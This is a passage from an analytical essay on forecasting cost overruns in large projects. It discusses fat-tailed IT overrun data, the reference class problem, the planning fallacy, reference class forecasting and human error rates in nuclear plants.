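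The baseline does not explain all the disagreement. In an earlier study of 58 Australian transport projects, Love himself measured overruns from the contract, and 95% of projects still overran. The Grattan Institute, an Australian think tank, found overruns in 65% of 51 projects it researched by hand, but in only 34% of the projects in a consultancy's database of 542. Flyvbjerg and colleagues attribute the low figure to Grattan's handling of the data. Grattan removed 56 projects with very large overruns as outliers, and assumed that a project had come in on budget if it found no public evidence to the contrary.

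The critics also object that Flyvbjerg's original sample of 258 transport projects does not represent transport projects in general. He agrees, and said so when he first published it. He argues that the true record is probably worse, because well-run projects keep better accounts and managers of disastrous ones have reason to withhold theirs. That is plausible, but it does not show how much worse. He also argues that the sample is big enough because his results are statistically significant, but significance tests address only chance variation, and a larger sample can be just as biased. Outsiders cannot easily check the data, because many sources share them only under nondisclosure agreements. In their rejoinder, *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era*, Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019) maintain that the data and conclusions rest on "methodological artifacts".

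Flyvbjerg and Bester point out that approval is another filter. Suppose ten proposed bridges would each cost $100 million, and unbiased estimates range from $80 million to $120 million. If the ministry approves only the bridges with estimates below $95 million, every bridge it builds will go over budget. The record gives the right overrun rate for approved bridges, but it exaggerates how far estimates for new proposals are likely to fall short. The record alone also can't show whether planners underestimate costs on purpose.

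### The record for IT projects

Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, collected data on 5,392 IT projects completed between 2002 and 2014. They asked 367 firms for data and 29 agreed. The 29 firms supplied data on 2,739 projects from 872 firms, because some of them were consultancies or software suppliers with many clients. Data on the other 2,653 projects came from 104 US government agencies through freedom of information requests.

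For 4,677 of the projects, the researchers could divide the actual cost by the estimate in the final business case. The median ratio was 1.0, so the typical project cost about what its planners expected, and underruns were about as common as overruns. But the mean ratio was 1.8, and the highest was 280, for a workflow project budgeted at $1,500 that cost $425,000.

A few projects can also dominate the dollar figures. The 1,156 private-sector projects with a known cost in dollars averaged $12.5 million, but one of them cost $8.7 billion, about 60% of the total. Without it, the average would be about $5 million. A typing error in that entry would distort the average just as much.

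The study leaves out canceled projects because organizations rarely record a final cost for them, so it cannot be used to estimate how often projects are canceled. The firms that volunteered data may also manage their projects better than most. But government agencies had to report their costs by law, and the researchers found no significant difference between the two sources in the pattern of large overruns. The pattern is therefore less likely to come from which firms chose to take part.

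### How a power law works

They found a power law, a kind of fat tail in which extreme outcomes are far more common than on a bell curve. On a bell curve, the chance of a result more than two standard deviations above the average is about 1 in 44. The chance of exceeding four standard deviations is about 700 times smaller, and the chance of exceeding eight is about 50 billion times smaller still. On a power law, doubling the size of the outcome always reduces the chance by the same factor.

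In the IT study, "size" is the ratio of actual to estimated cost. Above a threshold *x*₀, the density (the relative frequency of projects near size *x*) is proportional to *x*^−α. A project's chance of exceeding *x* is then (*x*/*x*₀)^−(α−1) times its chance of exceeding *x*₀.

If α is 2.5, doubling a cost threshold multiplies the chance that a project exceeds it by 2^−1.5, or about 0.35. So if 100 projects cost more than twice their budget, about 35 of them should cost more than four times their budget, 12 or 13 more than eight times, and 4 more than sixteen times. The average cost of projects above any threshold is (α−1)/(α−2) times the threshold, or three times here. Projects that exceed twice their budget therefore average six times their budget, and those that exceed ten times average thirty times.

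As α falls toward 2, that average grows without limit. Grouping the projects into bands from two to four times budget, four to eight, eight to sixteen and so on shows why. When α is 2.5, each band has 0.35 times as many projects as the one before, but they are twice as large, so it adds 0.71 times as much to the total. These additions shrink fast enough to keep the total finite. When α is 2, each band has half as many projects of twice the size, so every band adds the same amount and the total grows without limit. Below 2, each band adds more than the last. Statisticians say that the mean does not exist when α is 2 or less.

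Authors use two conventions for the exponent and often write α for both. The 2022 IT study uses the density exponent, as above. Others use the survival exponent, which describes the chance of exceeding a given size and is exactly one lower. The mean exists only if the density exponent is above 2, which is equivalent to a survival exponent above 1.

| Density exponent | Survival exponent | Doubling the size multiplies the chance by | Average above a threshold |
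|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.25 | 2 times the threshold |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.35 | 3 times |
| 2.3 | 1.3 | 0.41 | 4.3 times |
| 2.1 | 1.1 | 0.47 | 11 times |
| 1.92 | 0.92 | 0.53 | no finite average |

No project can cost an infinite amount, because its owners would eventually run out of money. But with a density exponent of 1.92, the average depends heavily on the upper limit, and past projects provide very little information about that limit. The average is about 5 times the threshold if the limit is 100 times the threshold, and about 12.5 times if the limit is 10,000 times.

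### Does the average IT overrun exist?

Flyvbjerg and colleagues fitted a power law with a density exponent of 2.3 to the 495 projects that cost more than twice their budget. Two statistical tests found no significant departure from the power law, and the main alternative, a skewed curve called the lognormal, fitted worse. Projects with small, medium and large budgets had similar tails, so tiny projects like the $1,500 one do not explain the result.

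The researchers then repeated the fit with different starting points, and the exponent fell below 2 for all those from 7.1 to 18.8 times budget. They concluded that cost overruns for IT projects have no underlying mean. A sample always has an average, such as the ratio of 1.8 here, but without an underlying mean, that average does not converge as the sample grows.

*Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) found an average overrun of 27% in an earlier, smaller sample of 1,471 IT projects, compared with 80% in the later study. Sample size may explain part of the increase, because larger samples from a fat-tailed distribution tend to contain larger extremes, but the two samples may also differ in other ways. With an exponent of 2.3, a sample ten times as large should have a largest overrun about six times as large.

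The evidence that the mean does not exist is weaker than a sample of 5,392 projects suggests, because only the far end of the tail determines whether a mean exists. By the fitted curve, only about 95 projects cost more than 7.1 times their budget, and about 27 cost more than 18.8 times. The actual numbers are probably somewhat higher, because projects above ten times budget were more common than the curve predicts. When the tail was taken to start above 18.8 times budget, the estimated exponent was no longer below 2. The data do not settle whether the mean exists, but they show that nobody can estimate the average reliably from a few thousand projects.

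*The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2026) compared IT with 22 other types of project. According to Percival's newsletter summary, the data cover 11,011 projects, including 5,360 in IT. Only 41% of the IT projects went over budget, compared with 97% of nuclear power projects and every Olympic Games. About 18% of the IT projects overran by more than half, which is near the middle of the range across project types. But those projects overran by 453% on average, so they alone add about 82 percentage points to the average overran for all IT projects. Although IT projects go over budget relatively rarely, the total cost of their overruns makes IT look like one of the most dangerous types of project.

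This comparison uses the survival exponent, which was above 1 for every project type except IT. The IT estimate of 0.92 corresponds to 1.92 in the 2022 study's convention, well below the 2.3 in that study's main fit. IT projects have not necessarily become riskier, since the 2022 data already gave exponents below 2 for some starting points.

### How one faulty component could ruin a project

Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest in the 2022 study that such extreme overruns come from chain reactions. The parts of an IT system depend on one another, so a change to the customer database may force changes in billing, which may force changes in managers' reports. They compare this to a forest fire, in which the damage from one lightning strike depends on how many clumps of trees are adjacent.

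They tested the idea in a computer simulation of a system with 300 components, each with a planned cost of one unit. About half the components had no others depending on them and most of the rest had between one and five, but one had 25 and another had 75. In each run, the program picked a component at random and raised its cost to as much as 280 units. The program then raised the cost of every component that depended on the first by the same amount, and continued along the chain.

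If the cost of an isolated component rises to 100 units, the project costs 399 units instead of 300, an overrun of 33%. If the same thing happens to the component with 75 dependents, the project costs at least 7,824 units, or 26 times its budget. Over 5,000 runs, the tail of the overruns roughly followed a power law with a density exponent of 2.5.

The simulation shows that chain reactions could produce a power law, but it is weak evidence that they produce the one seen in real projects. The simulated tail began at about 29 times budget, whereas the real one began at twice budget. The researchers also built some extremes into the simulation by giving two components far more dependents than the rest and by taking the limit of 280 from the worst project in their data. They acknowledge that they have not tested the mechanism on real projects. The simulation also leaves out managers who could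 redesign a component or stop the project, although in practice the size of an overrun depends partly on how long someone keeps paying.

### The chance of a loss and its size

Even without knowing the cause, one can compare how well the IT data support two different forecasts. About 10.6% of the 4,677 projects cost more than twice their budget. If a new project comes from the same population, this estimate of its chance of doing so has a sampling error of only about one percentage point.

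The average cost of the projects above that threshold is far less certain. The researchers estimated the exponent repeatedly from random resamples of their data and got an average of 2.35, with a standard deviation of 0.20. If the exponent is one standard deviation higher, projects above twice budget cost 5.6 times their budget on average. If it is one standard deviation lower, they cost 15 times their budget. At two standard deviations lower, the exponent is 1.95 and there is no finite average. For a $10 million project, the data support a chance of about 11% that the cost will exceed $20 million, but we cannot tell from them whether the average cost in that case is $56 million, $153 million or much more.

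Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about extreme events, has long argued that forecasters neglect this difference. He and the psychologist Philip Tetlock explain it in *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (2013). A binary prediction is about whether an event happens, while most real exposures depend on how large the event is. They argue that extreme events and model errors badly distort estimates of exposure but hardly affect binary predictions.

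Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, describes a trader who predicts that the market will rise but bets on a fall. His bet is consistent with his prediction because he thinks a fall is less likely but could be enormous. Similarly, suppose one computer system has a 20% chance of a serious overrun averaging 60% of its budget, and another has a 10% chance of one averaging 450%. The first is twice as likely to overrun seriously, but the second has an expected overrun of 45% of its budget, compared with 12% for the first.

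Taleb's mathematical point concerns the average loss above a high threshold. On a bell curve, that average is barely above the threshold, so knowing the chance of crossing it is nearly enough. On a power law, the average is a fixed multiple of the threshold, α/(α−1), where α is the survival exponent. Disasters then have no typical size, so a forecast of whether a project will be a disaster leaves out most of what a funder needs to know. Taleb compares a bet on that question to health insurance that pays the same lump sum to anyone who is "very ill", whatever the illness. He also claims that a good record on yes-or-no questions can sometimes be a sign of poor judgment about payoffs. That may be possible for some distributions, but he does not show that it is true of people who forecast projects.

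In 2022, Taleb and several co-authors criticized Tetlock's research on "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. They called it a "masquerade" that used these tournaments to assess extreme risks. In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) replied that the research had never aimed to assess such risks. US intelligence agencies wanted better answers to questions that would soon be resolved, and the organizers chose questions that experts thought had a 10% to 90% chance of resolving as yes.

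Tetlock and colleagues treat the two approaches as complementary. Better forecasters can detect more real threats for a given number of false alarms. In their illustration, superforecasters who catch 84% of real threats raise false alarms in 50% of harmless cases, while ordinary forecasters who catch the same share do so in 67%. How many false alarms to accept is a separate choice, and Taleb would accept a great many to avoid ruin. But Tetlock and colleagues argue that even he must implicitly judge probabilities when he dismisses some warnings as frivolous. Without such judgments, anyone with a frightening story could block any technology, from genetically modified crops to a particle collider.

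That is a strong objection to ignoring probabilities, but it does not make the probabilities of extreme events easier to estimate. Tetlock and colleagues concede that forecasting skill may fade toward zero as events become rarer, and say that nobody knows how rare events must be before it stops being useful. IT projects cost more than twice their budget often enough for forecasts of this to be checked. The fitted curve implies that about one project in 190 costs more than twenty times its budget, so a forecaster would need a record of many hundreds of projects to show any skill at predicting it. Yet if all budgets were equal, those projects would account for about half of the money spent on projects that cost more than twice their budget.

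## When is a project similar enough to past projects to use their record?

A record of several thousand projects helps a forecaster only if the new project resembles them. Knight thought that a manufacturer's decision to enlarge his works had too few close parallels for anyone to tabulate, whereas Bent Flyvbjerg and his co-workers report that hardly any project is unique. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because a project to build an unprecedented machine can still have many precedents for going over budget.

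### One project, several failure rates

A new patient-records system is a public IT project, a hospital project and a job for a particular supplier. Projects of each kind fail at a different rate, and the records don't show which rate applies to the new project. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, which the logician John Venn described in 1866. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach later proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist.

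That rule is hard to follow because narrower classes are more relevant but contain fewer cases. For example, a ministry might have these (invented) records, in which each class includes the one below it.

| Class | Projects | Canceled | Rate | Likely range of the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public IT projects | 2,000 | 300 | 15% | 13% to 17% |
| Hospital computer projects | 120 | 30 | 25% | 17% to 33% |
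| Replacements of patient-records systems | 10 | 4 | 40% | 9% to 71% |

The range is the rate plus or minus two standard errors. The standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the rate and *n* is the number of projects. The range accounts only for chance variation, so the narrow range in the top row is not evidence that 15% is the right rate for a hospital.

The insurance against cancellation described earlier costs $5 million and pays $20 million, so it is worth buying only if the chance of cancellation is above 25%. The public IT record is clear evidence against buying it, the hospital record is inconclusive, and the ten records systems are weak evidence for buying it.

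We can settle part of this from the records. Outside hospitals, the ministry canceled 270 of 1,880 projects, or 14%. The gap between that and the 25% for hospital projects is more than two and a half times its standard error, so hospital projects probably do fail more often and the top row is the wrong one to use. The ministry canceled 26 of the other 110 hospital projects, or 24%. The gap between that and the 40% for the ten projects is only about as large as its standard error, so it could easily be due to luck.

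A forecaster can compromise by averaging the hospital failure rate of 25% with the record of the ten closest cases, four of which failed. If she gives the hospital rate as much weight as 40 projects, her estimate is (10 + 4) ÷ (40 + 10), or 28%. If she gives it the weight of only ten projects, her estimate is about 33%. The right weight depends on how much failure rates really differ between kinds of hospital project, and with so few cases she has to judge that herself.

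Reichenbach's rule also gives no answer when two classes overlap but neither contains the other. Suppose the supplier has completed 19 of its last 20 public projects but has never worked for a hospital. Its own record suggests a 5% chance of cancellation, and the hospital record suggests 25%. No past project belongs to both classes, so there is no narrower record to use.

Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that this problem arises for versions of all the main interpretations of probability, including the one that treats probability as credence. Many philosophers have seen it as a problem only for people who define probability as a frequency. An official can state a credence of 0.2 without choosing a reference class, but if she wants to base it on past projects, she has to decide which ones to count.

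Sometimes the choice doesn't affect the decision. If the insurance cost $1.6 million, it would be worth buying at any chance above 8%, and all three ranges in the table lie above that. Past projects are similar enough for a given decision when no other reasonable way of grouping the cases would change what the official should do.

### The planning fallacy

People who plan a project rarely choose a class of similar past projects to compare it with. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) distinguishes singular information, which concerns the case at hand, from distributional information, which concerns the outcomes of similar cases. The paper argues that people rely mainly on singular information, even when it is scanty, and neglect distributional information. It calls the result the planning fallacy. Planners underestimate time and cost even when they know that earlier plans went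 wrong, and often even when underestimating carries a penalty.

This is partly because small risks add up. A building opens on time only if no delivery is late, no strike occurs and the weather stays normal. If there are ten independent disturbances, each with a 5% chance, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A planner who considers them one at a time can correctly judge each to be unlikely and still be wrong to assume that none will occur.

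*Uniqueness Bias* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2024) retells how Kahneman himself once made the mistake. He and some colleagues estimated that writing a textbook would take them about two years. The only experienced member of the group then said he could not recall such a book taking less than seven years, and that about 40% of them were never finished. The group carried on as before and finished eight years later.

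Kahneman and Tversky proposed a five-step remedy. The expert picks a reference class, estimates the distribution of outcomes in it, makes an intuitive estimate for the new case, assesses how well such intuitions usually predict, and moves the estimate toward the class average, further if they predict poorly. For example, a planner feels that a tunnel will overrun by 5%, while similar tunnels overran by 45% on average. Given two past tunnels, she would have correctly predicted which would overrun more 60% of the time. Kahneman and Tversky convert this to a rough correlation of 2 × 0.6 − 1, or 0.2, so that guessing, which is right half the time, scores 0. The forecast therefore moves a fifth of the way from the average of 45% toward her estimate of 5%, to 37%.

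Singular information narrows the range of likely outcomes by even less. Under standard statistical assumptions, including a bell curve, the range for one case is √(1 − ρ²) times the range for its class, where ρ is the correlation between predictions and outcomes. A correlation of 0.4 narrows the range by 8%, and a correlation of 0.2 by 2%. These figures are only a rough guide for projects whose outcomes have a fat tail. Kahneman and Tversky warned that nobody had systematically evaluated their procedure.

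They conceded that many prediction problems are "essentially unique", such as forecasting when someone would find an effective cure for leukemia. But they noticed that a forecaster can sometimes find a class of comparable projects by forecasting a different quantity. Even if the costs of developing two unrelated technologies aren't comparable, the percentages by which the projects went over budget may be, because those depend on how realistic planners tend to be.

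A factory extension that resembles no other still has a budget, and one can ask how far past extensions exceeded theirs. This answers only part of Knight's case, because his manufacturer also wanted to know whether the larger factory would be profitable, which depends on future sales as well as construction costs.

### A Hong Kong road, step by step

Flyvbjerg turned the idea into a simpler method called reference class forecasting, which Britain has required for large transport projects since 2004. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's major roadworks projects* (Flyvbjerg, Hon and Fok, 2016) describes three steps: identify a class of similar past projects, establish the distribution of their outcomes, and compare the new project with it. The method leaves out the planner's intuition and assumes that the project will do no better or worse than its class, which is equivalent to setting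 Kahneman and Tversky's correlation to zero.

For the first step, the researchers collected the 25 most recently completed Hong Kong road projects that cost more than HK$100 million. They then dropped those that started before mid-1993, when the government changed how its engineers estimated risk. A project's class therefore depends on both what its planners were building and how they prepared the budget.

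For the second step, the researchers compared inflation-adjusted final costs with estimates made at three stages, from early acceptance of a project to its readiness for bids. The estimates excluded any reserve. The researchers then used the distribution of overruns to calculate an uplift, the percentage to add to an estimate so that the chance of the final cost exceeding the new total falls to a chosen level.

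| Stage of the estimate | Cost uplift for a 50% chance of overrun | Cost uplift for a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Early acceptance | +13% | +44% |
| Funds earmarked | +7% | +34% |
| Ready for bids | −1% | +14% |

For the third step, take a new road with an early estimate of HK$500 million. A government that funds many roads and can offset overruns on some against savings on others might accept a 50% chance of overrun and budget HK$565 million. If this road has to stay within its own budget, a 20% chance is more suitable and the budget rises to HK$720 million. The corresponding uplifts for time are 26% and 75%, so planners who expect the road to open in eight years should allow about ten years in the first case and fourteen in the second.

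To check these uplifts, the researchers left out each of 18 projects in turn and calculated the uplifts from the other 17. The 50% uplift would have covered the omitted project in 9 cases and the 20% uplift in 14, close to the intended 50% and 80%. The check could hardly have failed, so it is little evidence for the researchers' conclusion that the class was robust. The 50% uplift is the median overrun of the other 17 projects, which always covers an omitted project with one of the nine lowest overruns and never one with one of the nine highest, so any 18 different numbers would give exactly 9. For the same reason, the count for the 20% uplift would always be 13 or 14. A real test would compare the uplifts with the overruns on roads that Hong Kong completed later.

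The researchers also had a much larger class of 863 road projects from 34 countries. About nine in ten of those went over budget, and the average overrun across all 863 was 20%. In Hong Kong, about seven in ten went over budget, and the average overrun was 11%. The difference in averages could be due to chance, but the difference in frequency probably was not. Hong Kong roads also took longer, averaging 8.9 years against 5.5. An official estimating the chance that the new road will go over budget would get about 90% from the larger class and 70% from the Hong Kong class. The Hong Kong figure is more relevant, but it comes from so few projects that its uncertainty range runs from below 50% to about 90%.

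### Do managers imagine that their projects are unique?

Managers who believe their project is one of a kind have no reason to consult a reference class of past projects. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues call this belief uniqueness bias when it is mistaken. Their 2024 study tests whether the belief is associated with poor results. They asked the managers of 219 finished IT projects to rate, from 1 to 10, how far they agreed that their project was unique and therefore hard to compare with others.

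Each extra point on the scale was associated with about five more percentage points of cost overrun. The 95% confidence interval runs from about one point to nine, so the link is fairly clear but could be weak or strong. The researchers had cost data for 167 of the projects. They had fewer data on delays and shortfalls in benefits, and found no significant link with either.

They also fitted a curve for the chance of an extreme overrun, which they defined as 76% or more. They report that the chance rises from 1% for projects rated 1 to 37% for projects rated 10, but their published coefficients give about 30% for a rating of 10. *The Uniqueness Trap*, a shorter article for managers by Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, presents the 37% as the share of top-rated projects that had extreme overruns, but it is a value from the fitted curve.

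To check whether the managers were right, the researchers searched 6,219 other projects for ones similar to the 59 rated 7 or higher. They found an earlier or simultaneous project of the same kind, in the same organization or industry, for each of them. Of the 23 projects rated 9 or 10, 18 replaced complex old systems, which is a common job. One manager gave a 10 to installing a standard warehouse package that his company already ran in nearly 1,000 other places, explaining that nobody had used it in the Czech Republic before.

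The researchers conclude that perceived and actual uniqueness are uncorrelated, but their check cannot show this. They looked for precedents only for projects that managers had rated highly unique, and judged none of those projects to be unique. A correlation needs variation in both quantities, and actual uniqueness did not vary among the projects they checked. The data do support the finding that managers who rated their projects highly unique had overlooked at least one precedent.

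Some of those managers may have rated their projects correctly, because the scale described a 7 as a project that was unique to parts of the team or its users. The Czech manager could find no local developers who knew the software, which is a real difficulty even if many other sites have solved it. Projects that are new to the people doing them may well overrun more often. If so, the ratings would predict overruns because they measure inexperience, even if no manager held a false belief.

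Managers also gave their ratings after the projects had ended, so someone whose project had cost twice its budget had a motive to call it unlike any other. Flyvbjerg and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot statistically rule this out. They argue that the ratings were more than an excuse for overruns, because projects with high ratings also tended to have complex processing, unknowns in the design and shifting requirements. But those features might have raised both the ratings and the costs. The features did not help to explain extreme overruns in the statistical model once it accounted for the ratings, which is some evidence against that explanation. This evidence is weak if managers remember failed projects as more complex than they were. The article for managers goes further than the study and calls the bias the cause of the overruns.

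Researchers could separate bias from novelty by collecting managers' ratings when each project is approved. Independent engineers who do not know how the project turned out could score how new the work was to the team and to the industry. If managers' ratings still predicted overruns among projects with the same scores, bias would be a more convincing explanation.

### How well has reference class forecasting worked?

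Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Reference class forecasting*, reviewed 61 papers on the method and found generally favorable but mixed results. Several of the favorable tests concern ordinary construction, where similar projects are plentiful. When Batselier and Vanhoucke applied the method to 23 completed construction projects, it predicted costs better than projections from progress and spending to date or computer simulations that draw a random cost for each part of the work. In an earlier test on a single project, it outperformed the other methods only when the reference class closely resembled that project.

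Bayram and Al-Jibouri studied 420 public buildings in Turkey and found the method most accurate before the design was complete. Once it was complete, statistical formulas based on the detailed estimates did better. One would expect this from Kahneman and Tversky's procedure, which gives a project's details more weight when they predict its cost well.

Some of the evidence for using reference classes is weaker than it seems. Park found that British forecasts using reference classes were more accurate than American forecasts using simulation. But the two countries also differ in how they plan, contract and pay for public works, so the method may not explain the difference in accuracy.

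Other tests of reference class forecasting found little or no benefit. Fridgeirsson examined 110 transport projects in Iceland and saw no pressing reason to adopt the method, because the road authority's own forecasts were already fairly accurate. Lordan-Perret and colleagues compared it with traditional estimates for dismantling nine American nuclear plants. Traditional methods sometimes did better at moderate confidence levels, while reference class forecasting tended to do better when the aim was to guard against large overruns.

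Better forecasts also do not always lead to better decisions. Jenkins and colleagues applied the method to 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank. They found that it would have stopped some projects that lost money, but also some whose benefits exceeded their costs. On balance, it would not have improved the economic return.

The best-known failure of reference class forecasting is Denmark's project to replace its railway signals. In 2009, parliament approved 23.6 billion kroner for the project, with a budget based on the method. Themsen (2019), in *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation*, reports that by about 2017 the managers expected to spend the whole reserve of 4.3 billion kroner, finish at least nine years late and deliver less than planned. He concludes that the method did not make the estimate accurate, because the people who produce an estimate shape it at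 every stage.

A single case cannot show whether the method works. A reserve is meant to be spent when things go wrong, though the nine-year delay and the reduced plans are more serious. Judging the method would require following a few dozen projects with such budgets and counting how many stayed within them. Most published tests instead use small sets of completed projects. Prater, Kirytopoulos and Ma, in a 2017 review cited by Cantarelli and colleagues, found no statistically validated experiments on the method outside engineering projects. The IT projects with the most extreme overruns are therefore among those on which the method has been tested least.

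### Bias or error?

Whether past overruns are a good guide to the next project depends on what caused them. Flyvbjerg (2021), in *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*, blames both honest optimism and strategic misrepresentation, the deliberate understating of costs to win approval. Kahneman and Dan Lovallo stressed optimism in a 2003 debate with him, but he and Kahneman later agreed that both occur, and that deception tends to dominate when the stakes and political pressure are high. Flyvbjerg quotes a consultant who asked an engineer why cost estimates were always too low. The engineer answered that "nothing would be built" if his firm gave the true figures. Such stories make deception credible, but they are not evidence of how common it is.

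Peter Love, Lavagnon Ika and Jeffrey Pinto put more weight on error. As Cantarelli and colleagues summarize their case, large projects are complex and uncertain, and people have limited foresight. Estimators are sometimes too pessimistic, and since they usually work in teams, colleagues may correct one person's optimism. But Flyvbjerg's side cites an experiment in which groups predicted completion times even more optimistically than individuals did. In 2022, Ika, Love and Pinto argued that bias and error together explain overruns better than either alone.

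Among transport projects, cost overruns are more common than underruns, which random, balanced errors would not produce. But this imbalance could arise without bias, because a forgotten item nearly always adds to the cost, and so do most changes of plan. In Flyvbjerg's own IT data, the typical project cost about what its planners expected, and a minority cost many times more. General optimism would have made the typical project exceed its estimate too, so complexity explains the IT pattern better.

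A forecaster can use a base rate without knowing which side is right about the causes, as long as those causes stay the same. If planners are honestly optimistic, an uplift corrects their estimates. But if sponsors deliberately understate costs, they can lower their first figure to make room for the uplift, and the old record no longer applies. Planners may also become more careful. A British transport official told Flyvbjerg's team in 2012 that the uplifts had become too high compared with actual project costs. If complexity is to blame, grouping projects by industry may be a mistake, since a simple railway may have more in common with a simple road than with a complex railway.

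### Projects with no precedent

Love and Pinto also object that reference class forecasting confuses risk with uncertainty, because no record can reveal dangers that nobody has thought of. This is only partly right, because a forecaster can count overruns without listing their causes. If an archaeological find delayed one past tunnel and a bankruptcy delayed another, both delays are in the record, even though nobody foresaw either. The record covers unforeseen causes as long as they keep occurring about as often, and causing overruns about as large, as before. It does not cover a kind of outcome that no past project has had, which is a case of radical uncertainty.

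A project of a new kind may have no obvious record. Sweden faced this problem when it had to decide how much its nuclear industry should pay into a fund for dismantling the country's reactors. No country had yet carried out a planned dismantling of a whole fleet, and when a Swedish official asked Flyvbjerg for help, Flyvbjerg at first said he had no relevant data. But the official's consultants had put the risk of extra cost lower than the risk Flyvbjerg had found for roads and railways. The official thought this absurd, since people have built roads for centuries. He proposed treating the risk for transport projects as a minimum and adjusting the payments as experience accumulated, and the government adopted the idea.

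The official showed that a number was too low without a record from which to calculate the right one. His comparison assumes that dismantling reactors is at least as risky as building a railway, which is plausible but which he could not have established by counting past cases. The comparison supports a minimum figure, which was enough for setting a first payment.

Nobody has built a commercial fusion power plant, so forecasters can't use the record of earlier ones to estimate its cost. Brown, Lux and Cowan suggest comparing fusion plants with other projects of similar novelty and complexity. But there is no agreed measure of novelty, and the forecast can vary greatly with the projects chosen. Nearly all the nuclear power projects in Flyvbjerg's data went over budget, but fewer than half of the IT projects did. A fusion plant would have both a reactor and a great deal of new software. Most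 engineers would probably think the nuclear projects more similar, and a high probability seems reasonable for a yes-or-no forecast of whether the plant will exceed its budget.

The comparison is much less useful for estimating how large the overrun will be or whether the plant will ever generate electricity at a price anyone will pay. Knight's claim is still persuasive here. Forecasters can always find a class of past projects for a fusion plant, but their choice of class largely determines the forecast, and they have no completed fusion plants to check that choice against.

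## Why is it hard to put odds on failures that people cause?

Engineers without past projects to count can still estimate how often a machine will fail from the failure rates of its parts. A valve in an unprecedented fusion plant may be the same model as thousands already in service, and it will probably stick about as often as they do. It is harder to predict from past projects how the people who build and run the plant will behave. They may slip at a routine task or misjudge a situation that nobody has met before. Some may benefit from misreporting what they know, and an outsider may attack the plant deliberately and adapt to its defenses. Past frequencies predict slips fairly well but deliberate attacks very poorly.

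### Slips at routine tasks

Slips, such as a nurse misreading a drug chart or a technician skipping a step, resemble the bursting champagne bottles in Knight's example because their rate changes little from year to year as long as the job stays the same. Engineers estimate that rate with human reliability analysis, mainly for nuclear plants and other systems where accidents are rare but severe.

An analyst lists the actions that people must take in an emergency and breaks each into steps. She gives each step a basic error probability from a handbook, simulator trials or expert judgment, then multiplies it by factors for conditions such as stress, training and display design. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) describes a method called CREAM, in which a constant shortage of time makes errors five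 times as likely.

Suppose an operator has to notice an alarm, choose the right procedure and close the right valve, with error probabilities of 0.3%, 0.1% and 0.2%. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is about 0.6%, and a constant shortage of time raises it to about 3%. If a colleague checks the work and misses one error in ten, the chance of an uncorrected error falls to 0.3%. But the colleague is also short of time and is looking at the same confusing display. If he misses half the errors, the chance is 1.5%, five times as high. The analyst has to judge how much one person's mistake raises the chance of the other's, and she can rarely work that out from a count of past errors.

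Error rates also vary a lot between workplaces. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) cites hospital studies that found errors in 1.2% to 31% of cases, with a median of about 5%. Some of that spread probably comes from different definitions of an error. Even so, a hospital's own record is a much safer guide to its error rate next year than another hospital's rate.

The NRC, which regulates American nuclear plants, took part in an international study that compared analysts' predictions of how control-room crews would perform with what the crews did. Fourteen licensed crews handled emergencies in a simulator, and the analysts made their predictions without knowing the results. The study found weaknesses in the methods the analysts used to identify what makes an action difficult and to turn that difficulty into a probability.

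Fourteen crews are too few to check a small probability directly. If the true error rate for an action were 19%, all 14 crews would still have about a 5% chance of getting it right. Simulator trials can therefore show that an analyst has rated a hard action as easy, but they can't distinguish an error rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 100.

### Misjudging a new situation

Reliability analysts distinguish errors of omission, such as skipping a required step, from errors of commission, such as turning the wrong control or taking an unnecessary action. They can list the required steps and ask how often people skip them, but nobody can list every unnecessary action an operator might take, so analysts usually leave errors of commission out of their models.

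Such errors contributed to the 1986 Chernobyl accident, and Benjamin and colleagues note that they were beyond the scope of the risk analyses of the time. In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the operators misread the state of the reactor, mainly because the control room lacked adequate instruments to diagnose it. The Reactor Safety Study, a detailed American assessment published in 1975, had not allowed for such a misreading.

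The Reactor Safety Study put the chance of an accident that melts the core at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Benjamin and colleagues count three such accidents, including Fukushima, in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide, or 1 in 5,000. At the predicted rate, there would be 0.75 accidents on average over that many reactor-years, and the chance of three or more would be only about 4%. The prediction was therefore probably too low, although it was made for American reactors and only one of the three accidents, Three Mile Island, happened at an American reactor.

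People also learn from their misjudgments, which changes how often failures occur. In a fuller version of the paper, Benjamin and colleagues report that about 28% of the first few launches of 19 rocket systems failed to reach orbit, compared with about 7% of all their launches. For the systems they examined more closely, the chance of failure typically halved after about 40 flights, because engineers fixed each fault after it appeared. A forecaster can thus use the record of other new rockets to estimate how often a new rocket will fail, even without knowing what its designers have overlooked. A ministry that builds only one computer system can't improve it over repeated attempts in this way.

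### Sponsors who gain from a low estimate

Competition for funds can reward strategic misrepresentation. Suppose five cities compete for one tunnel grant. Each tunnel will cost about $500 million, but the ministry favors the cheapest. A city that reports $500 million will lose to one that reports $350 million. Once digging starts, the ministry will probably pay the rest, because stopping would leave it with an unfinished tunnel. The winning figure then depends partly on how far the sponsor thinks it can understate the cost without being penalized.

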